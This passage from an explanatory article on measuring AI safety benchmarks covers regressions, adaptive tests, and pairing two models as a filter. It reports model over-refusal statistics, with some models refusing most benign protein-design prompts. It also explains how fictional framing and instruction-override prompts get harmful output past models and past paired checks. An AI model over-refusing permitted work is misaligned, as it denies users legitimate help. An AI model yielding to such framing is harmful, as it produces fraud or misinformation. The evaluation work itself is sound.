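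This gives 1,920 harmful prompts and 1,920 harmless ones. The tester collects three responses to each, which makes 11,520 per model, or about 230,000 for 20 models. The test is expensive but feasible, since Zhang and colleagues collected about 1.9 million responses.

A regression can then separate the reasons for failure. If P is the probability that a model gives an unsafe response to a harmful prompt,

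ln(P / (1 − P)) = μ + M + C + F + MC + MF + CF + G

where μ is the overall average and the other terms are as follows.

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| M | How readily this model fails in general |
| C | How hard the category is for all models |
| F | How much the framing changes failures in all models |
| MC | This model's particular weakness in one category |
| MF | This model's particular weakness to one framing |
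| CF | Whether a framing works especially well for one category, in all models |
| G | How hard this particular goal is |

The invented models A and B from the first table differ mainly in MC and MF. For model A, asking directly for misinformation instead of fraud adds 2.5 to the left-hand side, while fictional framing adds only 0.2 for misinformation and 0.7 for fraud. For model B, asking directly for misinformation instead of fraud adds nothing, but fictional framing adds 2.7 for misinformation and 2.5 for fraud.

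If M varies a lot between models while MC and MF hardly vary, then models differ mainly in one general tendency to fail. If models with a high MC for misinformation also tend to have a high MF for fiction, the two weaknesses are linked beyond that general tendency. If M varies little and MC and MF are unrelated, the weaknesses are separate. The tester should also fit the regression to the harmless prompts, with P as the probability of answering. A model with a high M in both regressions may be less strict in general.

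The number of models limits what the regression can show. With 20 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.5 between MC and MF has a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.77. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises treating results from fewer than five independent models as descriptive. It also recommends comparing models prompt by prompt instead of by their averages, because this removes differences in prompt difficulty.

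Government institutes have begun to promote regressions of this kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses them to estimate how hard each item is and where the variation in scores comes from. The UK's AI Security Institute built the HiBayES framework for data in which several models answer the same questions repeatedly across different domains.

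The choice of judge can matter more than the number of prompts. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judge models label 141 responses to prompts from the AILuminate benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the average safety score, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Using three judges and three wordings of their instructions, instead of one of each, reduced the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and eight repeats reduced it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

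The repeats in that study were judgements of the same response, so the result doesn't show that one response per prompt is enough, and Zhang and colleagues' simulations suggest that it often isn't. Messing also treats each response as a separate item, so the breakdown can't show whether a judge is lenient towards particular models. A crossed test can detect this leniency if the regression includes a term for each combination of model and judge.

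### Predicting one score from another

If two scores correlate strongly enough, a tester might measure one and skip the other. After using the first score to predict the second, the share of the second score's standard deviation that remains is

√(1 − r²)

Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so knowing a model's ability on one leaves 46% of the standard deviation in the other. AdvBench and Health-ORSC abilities correlate at 0.58, which leaves 81%. If models' failure rates under fictional framing have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a prediction for one model with no other information has a 95% margin of about ±29 points. Knowing a second score that correlates with the failure rate at 0.58 reduces the margin to ±24, and one that correlates at 0.89 reduces it to ±13.

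Someone choosing between two models may care only about which is safer. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the model that does better on one test also does better on the other with probability

½ + arcsin(r) / π

where the arcsine is in radians. This is about 85% for r = 0.89 and 70% for r = 0.58, compared with 50% for unrelated scores.

These figures assume that the two models come from the same varied population used to measure the correlation. A buyer usually compares a few good models with similar scores. If the shortlisted models vary only 30% as much on the first test as the full set does, a correlation of 0.89 falls to about 0.51. A HarmBench score may therefore be enough to rule out the worst models on SORRY-Bench but not much help in choosing between the best ones.

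### Sampling error

The 95% margin for a failure rate p measured on n prompts is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 80 prompts and a failure rate of 30%, the 95% margin of error is ±10 points. The margin for the difference between two such models is ±14 points if they answer different prompts, or ±10 if they answer the same prompts and their results correlate at 0.5. A margin of ±3 points for one model would take about 900 prompts.

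The crossed test has 80 fictional prompts about misinformation and 480 fictional prompts across all six categories. Using all 480, the test would measure a model's general weakness to fiction to within about 4 points at the same failure rate.

Repeating prompts improves the estimate less than adding new ones. A model tends to fail on the same prompts each time, so a second response to one prompt adds little information about the others. If two responses to the same prompt correlate at 0.6, five responses to each of the 80 prompts reduce the margin of error from ±10 to about ±8 points. Running 400 different prompts once each would cost about the same and reduce the margin to ±4.5 points. A few repeats are still worthwhile because they show how reliable the scores are.

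### Short tests

An adaptive test chooses each prompt according to how the model handled the previous ones. In the two-parameter item response model, a prompt with discrimination a, which a given model passes with probability P, provides information equal to

a²P(1 − P)

A prompt with a discrimination of 2 has an information value of 1 if the model passes it half the time, but only 0.19 if the model passes it 95% of the time. The test picks the most informative prompt remaining, updates its estimate of the model's ability, and repeats.

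*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested this on models not used to calibrate the prompts. About ten adaptively chosen prompts ranked models on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard almost as the full benchmarks did, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. Estimates of the full scores had 18% to 34% less error with these prompts than with ten random ones. The advantage shrank as the tests grew longer, and at 50 prompts random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

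In June 2026, Spagliardi and colleagues reported how many adaptive prompts they needed to rank ten held-out models at a time and reach a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full benchmark.

| Benchmark | Full size | Adaptive prompts needed | Random prompts at the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
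| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Not reached by 3,000 | 0.97 |

The last column gives the rank correlation for the same number of random prompts, scored by pass rate. On HarmBench, random prompts did as well as adaptive ones. On SafetyBench, random prompts reached a rank correlation of 0.90 with about 556 prompts, while adaptive selection hadn't reached 0.90 with 3,000.

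A short test can rank models well and still miss a serious weakness in one category. Six prompts can test at most six of AIR-Bench 2024's 314 narrow risks. Suppose a benchmark has 400 prompts in 20 equal categories, and a model fails on four of the 20 fraud prompts and no others. Its overall failure rate is 1%, so those failures barely affect its rank. Ten prompts chosen at random have about a 10% chance of including at least one of those four.

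Adaptive selection could be worse than random selection here, because it favours prompts on which earlier models disagreed. Both studies discard prompts that all or nearly all of the calibration models handled the same way. If every earlier model refused a request, a short test built this way will leave that request out, so it can't detect a new model that grants it.

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs roughly 3/p prompts, where p is the failure rate in the category being tested. That is exactly 59 prompts for a rate of 5% and 299 for a rate of 1%. The prompts have to come from that category, since a model's results in other categories won't reveal a weakness that is unusual for that model.

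Long tests can also reveal unusual profiles. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* uses a statistic that flags models whose passes and failures don't fit their estimated ability. The researchers told models to be extra cautious only in their weakest harm category, and the statistic flagged 90% of these runs. By design, it also flagged 10% of ordinary models. The same check might identify a model that is normally strict but unusually weak on misinformation, although the study didn't test this.

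### What a composite score rewards

A strict model scores high on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench but low on OR-Bench-Hard, so the scores partly cancel when averaged. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, 25 adaptive prompts recovered the ranking of models on this average with a correlation of 0.79. When the researchers reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores, so that a high score on all three benchmarks meant more refusals, the correlation rose to 0.96.

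The reversal makes the composite easier to estimate and a coherent measure of strictness, which is useful for research. But the composite is no better as a safety score and is a poor basis for choosing a model, because a model that refused every request, harmful or harmless, would get the highest possible mark. The paper recommends reporting distinct abilities separately. Similarly, a tester who averages direct misinformation with fictional fraud may get a precise ranking that hides which weakness each model has.

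### Average, worst case and expected use

Models rank differently from one category to another, so a buyer's choice of model can depend on how they combine the scores. In this invented example, three sensible rules for combining them lead to three different choices.

| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct misinformation | 4% | 12% | 36% |
| Direct fraud | 2% | 12% | 8% |
| Direct weapons requests | 2% | 8% | 4% |
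| Fictional fraud | 28% | 14% | 8% |
| **Average failure rate** | **9%** | 11.5% | 14% |
| **Highest failure rate** | 28% | **14%** | 36% |
| **Weighted for a fiction-writing service** | 23% | 13.4% | **10.6%** |

In the last row, we assume that 80% of the harmful requests the service receives use fictional framing, 10% ask directly for misinformation, 5% are about fraud and 5% are about weapons. The operator of a general chatbot might choose model X, and a news organisation certainly shouldn't choose model Z.

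The average across categories is reasonable when the buyer has no idea which harmful requests to expect, but it depends on how many categories the test-writers happened to include for each kind of harm. Weighting by expected use is better if the buyer has records of real requests, and the weights can also favor harms that matter more. But people who want to misuse a system will look for the requests it grants. If model X became popular for fraud, the share of fictional requests would probably rise.

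The highest failure rate is the safest measure to use against such people, but it is also the noisiest. If a model's true failure rate is 12% in each of the crossed test's 24 combinations, its highest measured rate will be about 19% by chance, with 80 prompts per combination. The regression reduces this problem by pulling extreme results towards the model's general pattern, but it may also understate a real weakness. It makes sense to retest the worst combination with new prompts before rejecting a model because of it.

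If failure rates in all categories were perfectly correlated, a buyer would usually choose the same model under any of the three rules. The weaker the correlations, the more the choice of rule matters.

### Why refusal rate misranks models

A model can lower its failure rate by refusing more requests of every kind. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues measured this in *RefusalBench* in May 2026, using 47 sets of three matched prompts about protein design. The prompts in a set describe the same task, but the proteins differ in risk: benign, borderline or dual-use (useful for legitimate research and potentially for harm). The researchers gave each of 19 models every prompt five times, and three judges labelled most of the responses.

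They then calculated Youden's J, which is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the refusal rate on benign ones. A model that refuses every prompt or none scores 0.

| Model | Overall refusal rate | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 0.671 |
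| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 |

Kimi K2.6 refused the most but hardly distinguished between benign and dual-use prompts. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh for overall refusals but had the highest J. The overall refusal rate rose by about 16 points from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7, but all of the increase came from benign and borderline prompts.

The dual-use prompts describe legitimate research, so it is debatable whether a model should refuse them. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts with explicitly harmful aims. Using these instead of the dual-use prompts raises Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's J from 0.132 to 0.922 and lowers GPT-5.4 Mini's from 0.379 to 0.064. Grok 4.20 still has the highest score, and Kimi K2.6 still scores below 0.1. The results at the extremes are therefore fairly robust, but the ranking in between depends on which prompts count as harmful.

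Youden's J also implies a particular trade-off between missed harmful requests and unnecessary refusals, which may not suit the buyer. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful and the models respond to all 1,000 as they did to the dual-use prompts. Opus 4.5 would grant none of the harmful requests but refuse about 326 harmless ones. Grok 4.20 would grant about two of the harmful requests and refuse about 30 harmless ones. Opus 4.5 is the better choice only if granting one harmful request is worse than refusing about 160 harmless ones. That judgment could well be right for dangerous biology, but it is much harder to justify for a false jobs figure.

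A simple refusal rate also misses partial answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave hedged, incomplete answers to 64.3% of the dual-use prompts, and none of these answers counted as refusals. Fictional requests may produce many partial answers, such as a scene with a con artist's half-written email, so judges should score how much harmful content a story contains.

The results depend on how the models were accessed as well as on the models themselves. Nearly all refusals from Anthropic's models cited safety policy, and Weidener and colleagues suggest that a filter outside the model may have produced many of them. When they tried four other system prompts on five models, refusal rates varied by 27 to 87 points for the three models from other developers and by at most 7 points for the two from Anthropic. Buyers should therefore test a model through the service and with the system prompt they intend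 to use.

They should also repeat the test later. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, one model's TruthfulQA results changed on 33.6% of items in two months, although its name stayed the same. Ordinary variation would have changed the results on about 2% of items.

RefusalBench doesn't cover misinformation or fiction, but the same calculation works for both. For misinformation, J would be the share of false articles refused minus the share of true articles refused. For fiction, it would be the share of harmful stories refused minus the share of harmless stories refused. A model with a high J on one and a low J on the other would be weak in only one area, which its overall refusal rate could hide.

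### A second model as a check

Models with the same score can fail on different prompts. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* identifies 41 pairs of models whose abilities were too similar for a 40-item test to separate on any benchmark. The models in a typical pair still gave different results on 1,052 of about 5,000 items, though some of those differences were noise.

A developer could take advantage of this by releasing an answer only if a second model would also grant the request. If each model fails on a share p of harmful requests, the chance that both fail is

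P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two models' failures across prompts, so it measures whether they fail on the same requests. It is different from the correlations across models discussed above.

If two models each fail on 10% of harmful requests (p = 0.1) and their failures are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), both fail on 1% of requests. If the correlation is 0.5, both fail on 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The second model then stops 45% of the first model's failures, instead of 90%.

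*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, October 2026) reports how often seven open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families failed on the same prompts. Of 6,000 prompts, 509 drew a harmful response from at least one model. Of those, 159 drew one from exactly one model, and 18 from all seven.

If the models had failed independently at their published rates, at least one would have failed on about 1,370 prompts. The actual number was much smaller because the models tended to fail on the same prompts. Given the published counts, the average correlation between two models' failures must be roughly 0.5 to 0.6.

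Models from the same family share more of their failures. On 43 prompts, all three Gemma models failed and no other model did. Every model failed on another 18, so all three Gemma models failed together on at least 61 prompts, compared with about one if their failures had been independent. Any of the Llama or Qwen models would have caught all 43 of the Gemma-only failures, while a second Gemma model would have caught none.

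These figures make failures look slightly more concentrated than they would among harmful requests alone, because nearly half of the prompts were harmless. Many of the "malicious" prompts were attempts to override a model's instructions and didn't ask for harmful content. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the only judge of the responses, so if it misunderstood a prompt, several models could appear to fail together. However, its labels agreed with those of two human annotators on 95% and 93% of a sample.

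If two models share a weakness to fiction, adding the second could help far less than their average failure rates suggest. Suppose each model fails on 2% of direct requests and 50% of fictional ones, and one harmful request in six is fictional. Each then fails on 10% overall. Even if their failures are independent within each kind of request, both fail on 4.2% of all harmful requests, not the 1% you would get by multiplying their overall rates. Someone who noticed the weakness and used only fiction would get past both models 25% of the time. Developers should measure joint failures separately for each combination of category and framing.

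Requiring both models to agree also makes the system stricter. If each model refuses 5% of harmless requests, the system will refuse between 5% and almost 10%, depending on how much the models' refusals overlap.

The second model can check the answer instead of the request. Mishra and colleagues trained Llama Guard to identify harmful interactions and scored it on a scale where guessing gives about 0.04 and a perfect classifier scores 1. It scored 0.052 when given only the prompt and 0.885 when also given the response. They found that classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full performance when given the first 30% of a response.

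Checking the model's answer should help with fraud requests framed as fiction, because a usable phishing email looks much the same inside a story. The checker may need to read more than the first 30% of the answer, though, since the email can come late in the story. Checking would probably help less with a false article about a recent event, because the checker may not have the information to tell that the claim is false either.
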